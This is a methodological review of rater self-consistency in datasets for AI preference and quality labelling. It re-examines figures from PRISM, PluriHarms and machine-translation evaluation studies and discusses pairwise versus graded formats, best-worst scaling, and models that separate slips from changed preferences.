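Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases in which the same person rated similar items more than once. One was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people and recorded 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each response on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number.

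Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person rated near-identical items. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 pairs (19.9%).

All but one of these 136 "near-identical" pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 70, the participant rated different responses to the same prompt, and those responses may have deserved different scores.

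In 44 of the 65 pairs, the same model had also produced both responses. The scores in these exact repeats differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. These pairs can't show how often raters are inconsistent, because the researchers selected only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points. Forty-four large changes would be much more alarming if PRISM contained 50 exact repeats than if it contained 600.

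In the most striking case, a participant typed "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Whatever the right score is, the average error is at least 30 points. It is smallest if the right score is the middle rating, 50, which makes the errors 40, 0 and 50. If the right score is 100, the average error is about 47 points.

Some of the 44 repeats may have been close together in time. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two responses from the same model to the same message. When the message was just "thank you", the model may have produced the same text twice, and the participant would have seen both copies together. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, so some participants may have left the slider in the middle instead of rating the same text again. In that case, the bound would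 still apply to the recorded scores, but the disagreement would come from the rating interface rather than a change of opinion.

### A mean gap that does not fit

For the same PRISM comparison, Ghafouri and colleagues report an average difference of 23.7 points between paired scores. The minimum average error would be half of this, or almost 12 points. However, the 23.7-point average is hard to reconcile with only 136 of 683 pairs differing by 15 points or more.

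An average of 23.7 over 683 pairs means a total difference of about 16,190 points. Assuming whole-number scores, the 547 pairs with smaller differences can contribute at most 14 points each, or 7,658 in total. The other 136 pairs would then have to average about 63 points. The 44 exact repeats among them average 35, so the remaining 92 would have to average 76. If the smaller differences averaged a more ordinary 5 points, the 136 pairs would have to average 99, the largest difference the scale allows.

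The paper's Appendix F gives very different counts. At the same similarity threshold of 0.90, it lists 43,933 pairs, of which 24,138 (54.9%) differ by at least 15 points. An average gap of 23.7 is plausible for that larger set. The paper also reports, alongside the 683 pairs, that the median participant gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their similar pairs, which is plausible for the larger set too.

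Most of the larger set may be different responses to the same prompt. In PRISM, up to four models answered each opening message, and the published totals imply roughly 42,000 pairs of answers to the same message. People should often score different answers differently, so we can't treat the 54.9% or the 23.7 points as evidence of self-contradiction unless we know how many responses were identical.

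The 65 pairs with identical responses set a small lower bound on the average error. The 44 exact repeats differ by 35 points on average, and the other 21 differ by at least 15. Even if the remaining pairs contain no error, the average error over all 683 pairs is at least 1.4 points. The true average could be much higher, but these data don't establish it.

### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

For the other dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7%).

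For four of the seven pairs, the researchers thought one prompt deserved a higher harm rating. For example, one prompt asks how a middle school records and shares grades, while its partner asks for a wider range of students' personal details. In about 106 of the 240 comparisons, the ratings differed in the expected direction by more than 15 points. The researchers classify these ratings as consistent in the appendix but count them as inconsistencies in the headline figure.

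The table covers the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent.

| Subject of the two prompts | People compared | Average ratings | Up to 15 points apart | 16–30 points apart | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63.3% | 14.4% | 22.2% |
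| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58.2% | 17.6% | 24.2% |
| All three | 281 | | 70.8% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

If the prompts in each pair had the same correct score, the average error in these ratings was at least 3.4 points. One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0, so that person's average error on them was at least 50 points.

The assumption is doubtful for the reactor prompts. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Their average ratings differ by 14.9 points, and random errors by 91 people would probably have averaged out to a smaller gap. Many raters may have seen a real difference in danger.

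The security prompts are better evidence of inconsistency. More than a third of people changed their rating by over 15 points, but the averages are almost equal, so the changes went in both directions. People were most consistent about the Goldman Sachs prompts, perhaps because the requests were clearly harmless and most ratings were near the bottom of the scale.

### Inconsistency and lower harm ratings

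Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings. When they split the PluriHarms annotators at the median inconsistency score, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

This inconsistency score compares an annotator's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, not repeated ratings from a retest. The researchers used three language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation expected if the same number of that annotator's ratings were drawn at random. A high score can therefore mean that the annotator distinguishes between mild and serious prompts on the same theme.

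Suppose five prompts about drugs have correct scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. One annotator gives these scores, while another gives every prompt an 80. The second annotator is off by an average of 34 points and rates the prompts 30 points more harmful on average than the first does. If the two annotators' ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, the second still looks more consistent. Annotators who judge by theme alone could therefore produce some of the reported correlation, so the correlation does not establish that unstable judgments are more permissive.

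According to the paper's abstract, removing inconsistent annotators raises mean ratings by over 13 points and changes the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Both figures seem too high. The 13.19 points is the difference between the mean ratings of the two halves of the group. If the halves are equal in size, removing one changes the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% appears to come from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and classified the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11, compared with drawing from everyone. If the simulation used all 150 prompts, removing inconsistent annotators changed 11.3% of the labels. Adding the two counts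 gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may explain the published figure. Even the 11.3% includes labels that might have changed if the researchers had removed a random half of the annotators, since the label of a prompt near the threshold can change with any new group.

### Repeated similarity ratings

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* includes a small planned retest. Eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Each saw three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the responses in reverse order. This gave 24 repeated ratings for each kind of similarity.

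| Rating | Same score both times | Average change | Minimum average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 points | 0.17 points |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 points | 0.13 points |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 points | 0.10 points |

None of the 24 repeated ratings changed by more than one point, whereas ratings from different annotators were more than one point apart in 16% to 22% of comparisons. But 24 repeats are too few to rule out occasional large changes. If 10% of repeated ratings changed by two points or more, a sample of 24 would include no such changes about 8% of the time.

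The task may also have been easier than rating quality. Annotators judged only how similar two responses were, and were told to ignore which was better. Someone can consistently recognize that two answers make the same points without having a consistent opinion of how good either one is. Because the gap was short, annotators may also have remembered their first scores.

### Scoring translations after two months

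Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, tested consistency over a much longer interval. Their annotators evaluated English-to-German translations, then evaluated the same documents in the same order two months later.

The researchers compared Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) with Error Span Annotation (ESA). In MQM, experts mark each error with its category and severity, and a formula subtracts five points for each major error and one for each minor error. In ESA, annotators mark errors and their severity but not their category, then choose an overall score from 0 to 100.

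| Measure | ESA, same annotator | MQM, same annotator | ESA, different annotators | MQM, different annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of scores | 0.403 | 0.189 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Kendall's tau-c | 0.149 | 0.207 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Agreement that a segment contains an error | 69.6% | 61.9% | 66.6% | 40.1% |

Kocmi and colleagues conclude that annotators agree with themselves more under ESA than under MQM. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely scores follow a straight line, is higher for ESA, but Kendall's tau-c, which measures whether both rounds put translations in a similar order, is higher for MQM, so the paper's statement that ESA scores higher on every measure is wrong.

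Individual scores changed a lot by either measure. If the usual assumptions hold, the Pearson correlations imply a standard error of measurement of 0.77 SD for ESA and 0.90 SD for MQM. The random error in a single score was thus nearly as large as the spread of scores across all the translations.

Surprisingly, for both methods, Pearson correlations were higher between different annotators than between the same annotators' first and repeated scores. This can happen if the other group's scores contain less random error, or if the original annotators took less care when they repeated the work. The MQM comparison also used scores from an earlier evaluation, whose annotators worked with different software and marked about seven times as many errors.

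The last row of the table shows how often annotators who marked an error in a segment (a short passage of the translation) also marked one there in the other round. Under ESA, they marked no error in 30.4% of these segments in the other round. If each segment either contained an error or did not, at least 15.2% of the judgments about these segments were wrong. For MQM, the minimum is 19.1%.

Agreement on the errors themselves was lower still. When the same annotators repeated the MQM task, only 29.3% of their marks overlapped by at least one character. Requiring the same severity and category reduced this to 11.6%. The paper's caption labels these figures as ESA, but ESA has no error categories, and the text presents them as MQM results.

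Noisy scores can still produce a dependable ranking of translation systems. ESA and MQM each ordered 94.9% of the system pairs the same way as the earlier MQM evaluation. Averaging over about 156 segments per system reduces independent random errors by a factor of about 12.5.

### Reviewing earlier marks

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review existing marks instead of starting again. The translators could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones. They did not know whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or a computer's. The table shows the results when they reviewed their own work, as percentages of the original number of marks.

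| Decision on review | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Changed | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Deleted | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Newly added | 30.1% | 41.0% |

If each translation has one right set of marks, every change, deletion or addition means the translator made a mistake in at least one of the two passes. That is about 49 mistakes per 100 original marks for Chinese to English and 58 for English to German. Most of the revisions were additions, and Riley and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of a second pass is finding errors the translator missed the first time.

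The translators could see their first marks, so this was not a blind retest. They kept more than 80% of those marks, while fewer than 30% overlapped when Kocmi and colleagues' annotators started from scratch. The two studies used different texts and raters, but part of the gap is probably because it is easy to accept a mark that is already there.

Riley and colleagues measured this tendency by adding false error marks to one document per language pair. Translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German ones. One translator kept 78.8% of them.

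The second pass nevertheless seems to have improved the work overall. The researchers scored how closely two translators' marks matched, character by character, on a scale from 0 to 1. For English to German, the score was 0.324 between two first passes. It rose to 0.346 when one translator had reviewed their own marks, and to 0.384 when the other set had also been reviewed by a third translator. No translator contributed to both sets, so the increase cannot come from translators copying marks from the other set.

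## Comparing pairwise and graded formats

Many researchers assume that people are more consistent when they compare two responses than when they score each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) point out in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* that developers usually train on pairwise labels because they expect these to be higher quality. Self-disagreement rates can't test this assumption directly, because they depend on the answer options as well as the rater.

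### Why raw rates mislead

Suppose a rater scores responses on a 100-point scale with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. Two scores for the same response match exactly only about 3% of the time, so the rater's self-disagreement rate is about 97%. Someone who chooses between two responses by tossing a coin has a self-disagreement rate of only 50%, although their answers carry no information.

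Researchers can group scores into bands and count only changes from one band to another. Kocmi and colleagues object that the result depends on where the boundaries fall and that the method favours formats that already have few categories. Some formats also produce many more identical scores than others. In the translation data they used, 30.8% of segments had no marked errors under MQM and so shared the top score, while only 5.2% received 100 from annotators who scored the translations directly.

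The treatment of ties can even change which format shows higher agreement. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of chatbot responses from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. They scored each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better response in each pair or reported no preference. The researchers treated the higher-scored response in each pair as the preferred one. Two raters gave the same verdict on 54% of pairs when they scored and 59% when they chose. Counting a tie from either rater as agreement raises these figures to 86% for scoring and 81% for choosing.

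Kappa doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on label frequencies, which differ between formats, as well as on agreement. The *PairPref* data show this dependence. If a project randomizes the order of the responses in each pair, the better one is on the left about half the time, whereas raters who grade single responses may accept 90% of them. Raw agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of 0.80 for the pairs and 0.44 for the grades.

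### Turning scores into preferences

A fairer comparison converts both rounds of scores into preferences and counts how often the preference reverses. Suppose response A is truly Δ points better than B, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The variances of the two errors add, so the difference between the scores has an average of Δ and a standard deviation of s√2. The scores imply the wrong preference if this difference comes out negative, which happens with probability

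e = Φ(−Δ/(s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the rater scores both responses again with new independent errors, the two implied preferences conflict with probability 2e(1 − e), as for any item with two labels. The table uses an s of 10 points.

| True difference | Wrong preference | Self-disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 36% | 46% |
| 10 points | 24% | 36% |
| 20 points | 8% | 14% |
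| 30 points | 2% | 3% |

The rater who almost never gives a response the same score twice therefore still gives fairly stable preferences when responses are far apart. A constant bias does not affect these figures, since adding 15 points to every score leaves the order unchanged.

Even if a project publishes only the retest correlation of its scores, r, readers can roughly convert it to a pairwise self-disagreement rate. If scores are normally distributed, the probability that the two rounds imply opposite preferences between two randomly chosen items is arccos(r)/π, with the angle in radians. This gives a self-disagreement rate of 14% for a correlation of 0.9 and 33% for a correlation of 0.5.

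Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, report retest correlations that can be converted this way. Twenty-two university staff scored weather forecasts on a seven-point scale, and eight linguistics students scored descriptions of images with a slider from 0 to 100. Both groups later repeated the whole experiment. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.70, which implies that preferences between two random texts would reverse 25% to 30% of the time.

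The judges who compared translations for WMT in 2016 had a similar rate, 32.7%, but they judged different texts, and their rate includes changes to and from a tie. The converted figures may also be too low, because if Belz and Kow pooled all raters' scores, consistent differences in how generously raters scored would have raised the correlation without making any rater's own ranking more stable.

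### When direct comparison should help

The formula for converted scores is a special case of a much older model of direct comparison, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927 as the law of comparative judgement. In this model, a person's impression of each item varies normally from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the item that seems better at that moment. If the impressions of A and B have standard deviations s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> and a correlation of c, the probability of choosing correctly is

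Φ(Δ/√(s<sub>A</sub>² + s<sub>B</sub>² − 2c s<sub>A</sub>s<sub>B</sub>)).

With equal standard deviations and no correlation, the probability of a wrong choice is the same as for converted scores. The standard formula for training reward models is nearly the same model, but it uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

Direct comparison has an advantage when c is positive, which can happen if a rater's standards drift. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) notes that annotators may reinterpret part of a scale after seeing more examples. If a rater scores A on Monday, becomes 10 points stricter overnight, and scores B on Tuesday, A gains an undeserved 10 points over B. A rater who compares the two side by side applies the same standard to both, so the drift doesn't favor either one.

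Suppose drift accounts for half the variance of each score in the earlier example. Removing it lowers the standard deviation of the difference from 14.1 to 10 points. For responses 20 points apart, the rate of wrong preferences falls from 8% to 2%, and self-disagreement falls from 14% to 4%. For responses 5 points apart, self-disagreement falls only from 46% to 43%, because the remaining error is large compared with the 5-point gap.

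A graded format can have much of the same advantage if raters score both responses in quick succession. In the rating task in *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021), participants judged the gestures of animated characters and had to score both videos in a pair before moving on, so any drift between days would have affected both scores about equally.

Comparison does not remove errors that concern only one response, such as overlooking a false claim, and it can add new ones. A rater may favour the response on the left, or give accuracy more weight than style on one day and less on the next. If raters check each response against a fixed standard, such as whether it contains a particular fact, comparison has little drift to cancel, and the added errors may make it less stable than scoring.

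### Retests in both formats

The most direct test comes from Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They selected 400 pairs of German-to-English machine translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students scored the 800 translations individually from 1 to 5. In the pairwise task, 14 students chose the better translation in each pair or reported no preference. Both tasks later repeated the same 100 pairs, shown as 200 single translations in the scoring task.

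The researchers measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, and can also account for how far apart two answers are. Alpha averaged 0.51 for pairwise labels and 0.40 for scores. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and its 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.26, so pairwise labels could be much more repeatable than scores or no more repeatable.

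Alpha isn't directly comparable across the two formats either, since it depends on how much the translations vary in quality and on how raters use the labels. Kreutzer and colleagues' design would support a better test because both tasks repeated the same texts. An analyst could convert each round of scores into preferences, then compare how often those preferences reverse between rounds with how often the pairwise judgments do. The researchers released the ratings, so this would need no new labels.

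Belz and Kow, in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010), also conclude that evaluators are more self-consistent with preferences. They ran three pairs of experiments in which raters either scored single texts or moved a slider toward the better of two texts, further for a stronger preference. They could measure self-consistency in only one of the three, where raters judged how Wikipedia texts referred to people. It was 0.69 for preferences and 0.53 for scores when raters judged clarity, but 0.71 and 0.72 when they judged fluency. (The measure is Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all rankings are identical.)

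These figures do not come from a true retest, because each of the ten raters saw each of the 30 texts only once, for 300 trials in total. The repeated judgments must therefore concern the same computer system's output on different texts. A rater who never changed their mind about a text could still score low on consistency if a system wrote some texts well and others badly.

### Agreement between different raters

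Other studies of the two formats measured only agreement between raters. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each translation in several formats. In one, the translators marked errors in a single translation, and the researchers converted the resulting scores into preferences. In another, the translators chose the better of two translations.

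The table shows between-rater agreement in these studies and in those that measured self-agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, but values from different measures are not comparable.

| Study | Material | Measure | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belz and Kow, 2010 | Wikipedia texts, clarity | Kendall's W | 0.543 | 0.717 |
| | Wikipedia texts, fluency | Kendall's W | 0.760 | 0.725 |
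| | Weather forecasts, clarity | Kendall's W | 0.497 | 0.626 |
| | Weather forecasts, readability | Kendall's W | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| | Image descriptions, adequacy | Kendall's W | 0.471 | 0.573 |
| | Image descriptions, fluency | Kendall's W | 0.676 | 0.654 |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | German to English | Alpha | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| Song and colleagues | Chinese to English | Alpha | 0.218 | 0.238 |
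| | English to German | Alpha | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chatbot responses | Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Comparing has a higher figure than scoring in eight of the ten rows, but in five of those the gap is about 0.02 or less. One of the two exceptions, the fluency of image descriptions, may be an artefact of the number of judges. Kendall's W tends to be higher when there are fewer judges, and eight people scored the descriptions while 28 compared them. If each person counts as one judge, the fluency figures correspond to average correlations between two raters of 0.63 for scoring and 0.64 for comparing.

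In Kreutzer and colleagues' data, standardising each person's scores to remove differences in strictness reverses the order, raising alpha for scoring from 0.231 to 0.282. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) describes the same experiment and reports a much larger advantage for scores, 0.51 against 0.39. Those figures cover only the raters who remained after the researchers removed the less self-consistent ones. That left eight of the 16 scorers but only five of the 14 students who compared pairs, and the cut-offs differed between the two groups. The gap may therefore reflect which raters remained rather than the format.

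Song and colleagues' annotators agreed most in a third format, marking errors in two translations side by side. Alpha was 0.251 for Chinese to English and 0.359 for English to German. The researchers suggest that choosing a winner without marking errors is harder because annotators must weigh accuracy, style and other qualities at once. They acknowledge that neither side-by-side format significantly increased agreement among these experts.

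The side-by-side view had a clearer effect on how consistently each annotator marked an error that appeared in both translations. For Chinese to English, annotators were consistent 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 68% when they saw both. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. This measure is closer to self-agreement because the same person judges the same error twice. However, annotators who see both translations can copy a mark from one to the other, which they could not do in a blind retest.

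Consistency also rose between translations that did not appear together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% for English to German. This improvement was smaller, and copying is less likely to explain it. But the annotators marked single translations in 2023 and pairs in 2024, so experience or other changes in their work may account for some of the gain.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found that students' scores for two responses implied the same verdict as their direct choice for 60% of pairs, and the opposite preference for 12%. If each pair had one right answer and both tasks asked the same question, at least 6% of all verdicts across the two formats were wrong. Counting the other conflicts would raise the minimum to 20%, but that would treat two equal scores as a claim that the responses are equally good. On a five-point scale, a rater can give two responses a 4 and still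 prefer one of them.

The researchers conclude that the formats may measure different things. They also found strong disagreement between raters on different items in each format. But only two people judged each item, so one careless answer could make an item look ambiguous in one format and straightforward in the other. Repeating some items within each format would show how much of the difference came from raters' ordinary inconsistency.

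### Best–worst scaling

Pairwise labelling becomes expensive when there are many items to rank, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Best–worst scaling reduces the number of questions by showing raters several items at once, usually four, and asking for the best and the worst. If a rater sees A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, those two choices settle five of the six comparisons, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which raters chose it as best, minus the share in which they chose it as worst.

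Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with their nine-point scale of positive and negative sentiment, using 3,207 words and phrases. They randomly split each set of answers in half, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. The gap was largest for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale.

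This measures how well two groups of people agree after averaging. Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated items for the same worker only on the rating scale, so their study cannot show which format makes individuals more consistent. Wolfert and colleagues cite an experiment by Burton and colleagues that tested this. When participants judged the attractiveness of faces, best–worst scaling had better test–retest reliability than a rating scale.

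Best–worst scaling also requires raters to read more for each answer. Kiritchenko and Mohammad report that it matched the rating scale's 0.95 with 30% as many answers. But each answer covered four terms, so every term appeared 12 times, compared with 10 on the rating scale. The extra reading takes little time when the terms are single words, but it could cancel out the saving for long chatbot responses, where reading may take most of a rater's time.

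### Repeatability and bias

The evidence so far weakly suggests that pairwise comparison is more repeatable than grading. Kreutzer and colleagues' retest supports this but does not establish it, and the differences between raters are often too small to matter. Even a clear advantage in repeatability would not show that pairwise labels are more accurate, because a format can reduce random error without removing bias.

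Suppose a rater favours longer responses by 10 points, and the shorter response in a pair is truly 5 points better. The longer one then seems 5 points better on average. If the random error in the difference has a standard deviation of 14.1 points, the rater picks the wrong response 64% of the time and changes their choice on 46% of repeats. If side-by-side comparison cuts the standard deviation to 5 points, the rater changes their choice on only 27% of repeats but picks the wrong response 84% of the time.

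Using both formats can help detect some biases. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, raters preferred the first response in 43% of cases and the second in 37%, possibly because of the order of the responses. But first responses also received somewhat higher scores when raters saw them alone, so the researchers attribute the difference to quality. This check would not reveal a preference for long responses, because that preference could affect both scores and comparisons.

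To test how useful each kind of label was for training, Kreutzer and colleagues also trained one model to predict the standardised scores and another on the pairwise choices. They then compared the models' rankings of translations with the amount of editing needed to match human references. The model trained on scores did better, although the pairwise labels had higher average self-agreement. Scores also record how large a difference is, which pairwise choices do not.

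## When a changed answer is not a mistake

Every bound so far assumes that each item has one correct label, which stays the same each time the item is presented. This assumption can fail in both pairwise and graded formats, and when it does, the calculated minimum error rate can exceed the true one.

The assumption may fail for some items in a dataset and hold for the rest. Suppose that at most a share s of the repeated items lack a fixed right label. Even if all of those items produced conflicts, at least d − s of the items would have both a fixed right label and conflicting answers. Counting only the mistakes on these items gives

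ε ≥ (d − s)/2.

In the memory study, where d was 32%, the minimum error rate drops from 16% to 11% if a tenth of the pairs had no fixed right answer, and to zero if a third had none. The share of such pairs, s, can't be calculated from the retest and has to come from a judgment about the task.

### Two equally good responses

If two responses are equally good and the rater must pick one, neither choice is wrong. Suppose 40% of pairs are exact ties, where the rater chooses at random, and the rater always picks the better response in the other 60%. The self-disagreement rate is then 20%, which seems to imply that at least 10% of the labels are wrong, although none are.

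A tie option gives pairs of about equal quality one correct label, "about the same". But it also creates a new borderline between a tie and a slight preference. If the instructions don't specify how small a difference counts as a tie, a rater who answers "slightly better" one day and "about the same" the next may have followed the instructions both times.

People also vary their answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) repeated some questions far apart, as in earlier experiments, and others in a row after telling participants to expect them. A large majority of participants varied their answers in both cases. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) gives the share for the announced repeats as 71%. Forgetting is unlikely to explain these changes, since the same question returned immediately and with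 a warning.

*Deliberately Stochastic* treats this result as evidence that people choose to vary their answers. It also cites an experiment by Dwenger and colleagues in which many participants let a lottery decide between the options. People choosing for their own benefit may have a reason to vary their choices, such as avoiding regret. A rater who earns the same amount whichever response they pick has less reason to, so deliberate variation may be rarer in labelling work.

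### Changes of mind

When a rater changes a label for a good reason, the first label may or may not have been wrong, depending on what they were asked. Suppose a rater marks a summary as accurate, later learns that one of its dates is false, and then marks it as inaccurate. The first label was a mistake, because the summary always contained the error, and it correctly counts toward the bound. But if someone prefers a long explanation while a topic is new to them and a short one a week later, both labels can be right.

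An ordinary retest cannot distinguish a changed preference from a slip, such as misreading a response or pressing the wrong button. Birnbaum's true-and-error model can distinguish them if people answer each question at least twice in every session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that true preferences stay fixed within a session but may change between sessions, so it counts every reversal within a session as a slip.

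In a simple version with two options, every answer has the same chance e of being a slip. The conflict rate within a session is then w = 2e(1 − e), as before. Let c be the probability that a person's true preference differs between two sessions. If it stays the same, answers from the two sessions conflict with probability w. If it changes, they conflict unless exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability 1 − w. So

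conflict rate between sessions = (1 − c)w + c(1 − w).

Suppose raters contradict themselves on 18% of repeats within a session and 34% between sessions. The first figure implies a slip rate of 10%, and the two together imply that true preferences changed on 25% of items. A researcher who had only one answer from each session would calculate a minimum error rate of 17%, half of the 34%, which is well above the actual slip rate. Repeats within a session give a valid minimum of 9%.

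The accuracy of the separation between slips and changed preferences depends on the model's assumptions. If people deliberately vary their answers within a session, the estimated slip rate will be too high. If they repeat answers from memory, it will be too low. If raters in the example copied half of their repeated answers within a session from memory, the within-session conflict rate would fall to 9%. The model's estimates would then be a slip rate of about 5% and changed preferences on about 30% of items.

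Some evidence suggests that preferences between gambles drift. In *Testing Transitivity*, 21 of 22 participants reversed their choices more often between sessions that were further apart. The relationship was not statistically significant for seven participants, four of whom could have had the same preferences throughout.

These experiments often require several sessions of an hour or more each, according to *Individual true and error model*. A labelling project could pool answers across raters and use fewer repeats, but it would still need two answers per item in each of two sessions, twice as many as an ordinary retest.

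### No view until asked

Some people may have no opinion about an item before a researcher asks for one. Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that this was common in political surveys, where people without an opinion politely pick an answer almost at random. Psychologists call such answers non-attitudes.

Converse compared interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In the simplest form of his model, each person either has a fixed opinion or answers at random. Anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must be guessing, so their second answer should not predict their third. Answers to a question about power and housing fit this prediction almost exactly.

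The result is good evidence against lasting changes of mind, because people who had switched sides by 1958 would have tended to repeat their new answer in 1960. But it doesn't show that the people who changed their answers had no opinion. Suppose everyone has a firm opinion on a two-way question but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. When someone's first two answers conflict, either one is equally likely to be the mistake, so the second answer again does not predict the third.

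Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that other scholars strongly challenged Converse's conclusion. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, for example, examines the same three rounds of interviews and rejects the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans held true attitudes. It defines "attitude" in a way that allows a person's answers to vary over time.

A second line of research comes from psychology. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, Slovic (1995) argued that people build a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking of options in their heads. This would explain why people choose differently depending on whether they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

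Ghafouri and colleagues combine the two ideas in a classification of raters' answers. The last column of the table shows how they sorted the 44 exact repeats in the PRISM data whose scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Type of answer | Origin | Information about preferences | Suggested treatment | PRISM cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers to complete the task | None | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
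| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Weak | Improve the questions and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The measurement fails, for example because the rater misreads the task | None | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the rater's values or tastes, which may not be fully settled | Strongest | Use it for training and preserve differences between people | 1 |

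The single genuine preference is not evidence that such preferences are rare, because stable ratings could not enter this sample.

In all 44 cases, a participant gave the same response two very different scores, so the researchers had to classify the cases by content rather than behaviour. They labelled changed ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting contains nothing to have a preference about. One participant rated a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 the other. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. They also report that the type of content strongly predicted the classification, but this is largely because they used content to classify the cases.

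The four types affect the bound differently. If a rater misreads a response and gives it the wrong score, the conflict between their two scores reveals a real mistake. If the rater has no preference, there may be no right answer, in which case neither score is wrong.

### Variation as information

Suppose someone picks response A three times in four. A natural interpretation is that they have a weak preference for A, and the split between their answers measures how weak it is. Economists build random utility models on this idea, and the standard formula for training reward models is one of them.

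On this view, treating the fourth answer as a mistake would make the data worse. If a project replaced it with another A, the formula's fit to the labels would keep improving as the gap between the two scores grew, without limit. The reward model would learn an overwhelming preference for A, and the replacement would have removed the evidence that the preference was weak.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this argument. They agree that training on such variation can be defensible, and that a weak preference is often the right interpretation when someone weighs legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. But they object that the same split can have other causes. A rater who always picks the left-hand response will choose A three times in four if A appears on the left three times in four, and a reward model should not learn from that. Other raters may have no preference.

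The second problem matters when a project combines answers from many people. Suppose that in one group, 60% of raters always prefer A and the other 40% have no view and toss a coin. A receives 80% of the votes, as it would in a second group where every rater had a weak preference and chose A 80% of the time. One label per rater is not enough to distinguish the two groups. In a retest, raters would contradict themselves on 20% of repeats in the first group and 32% in the second.

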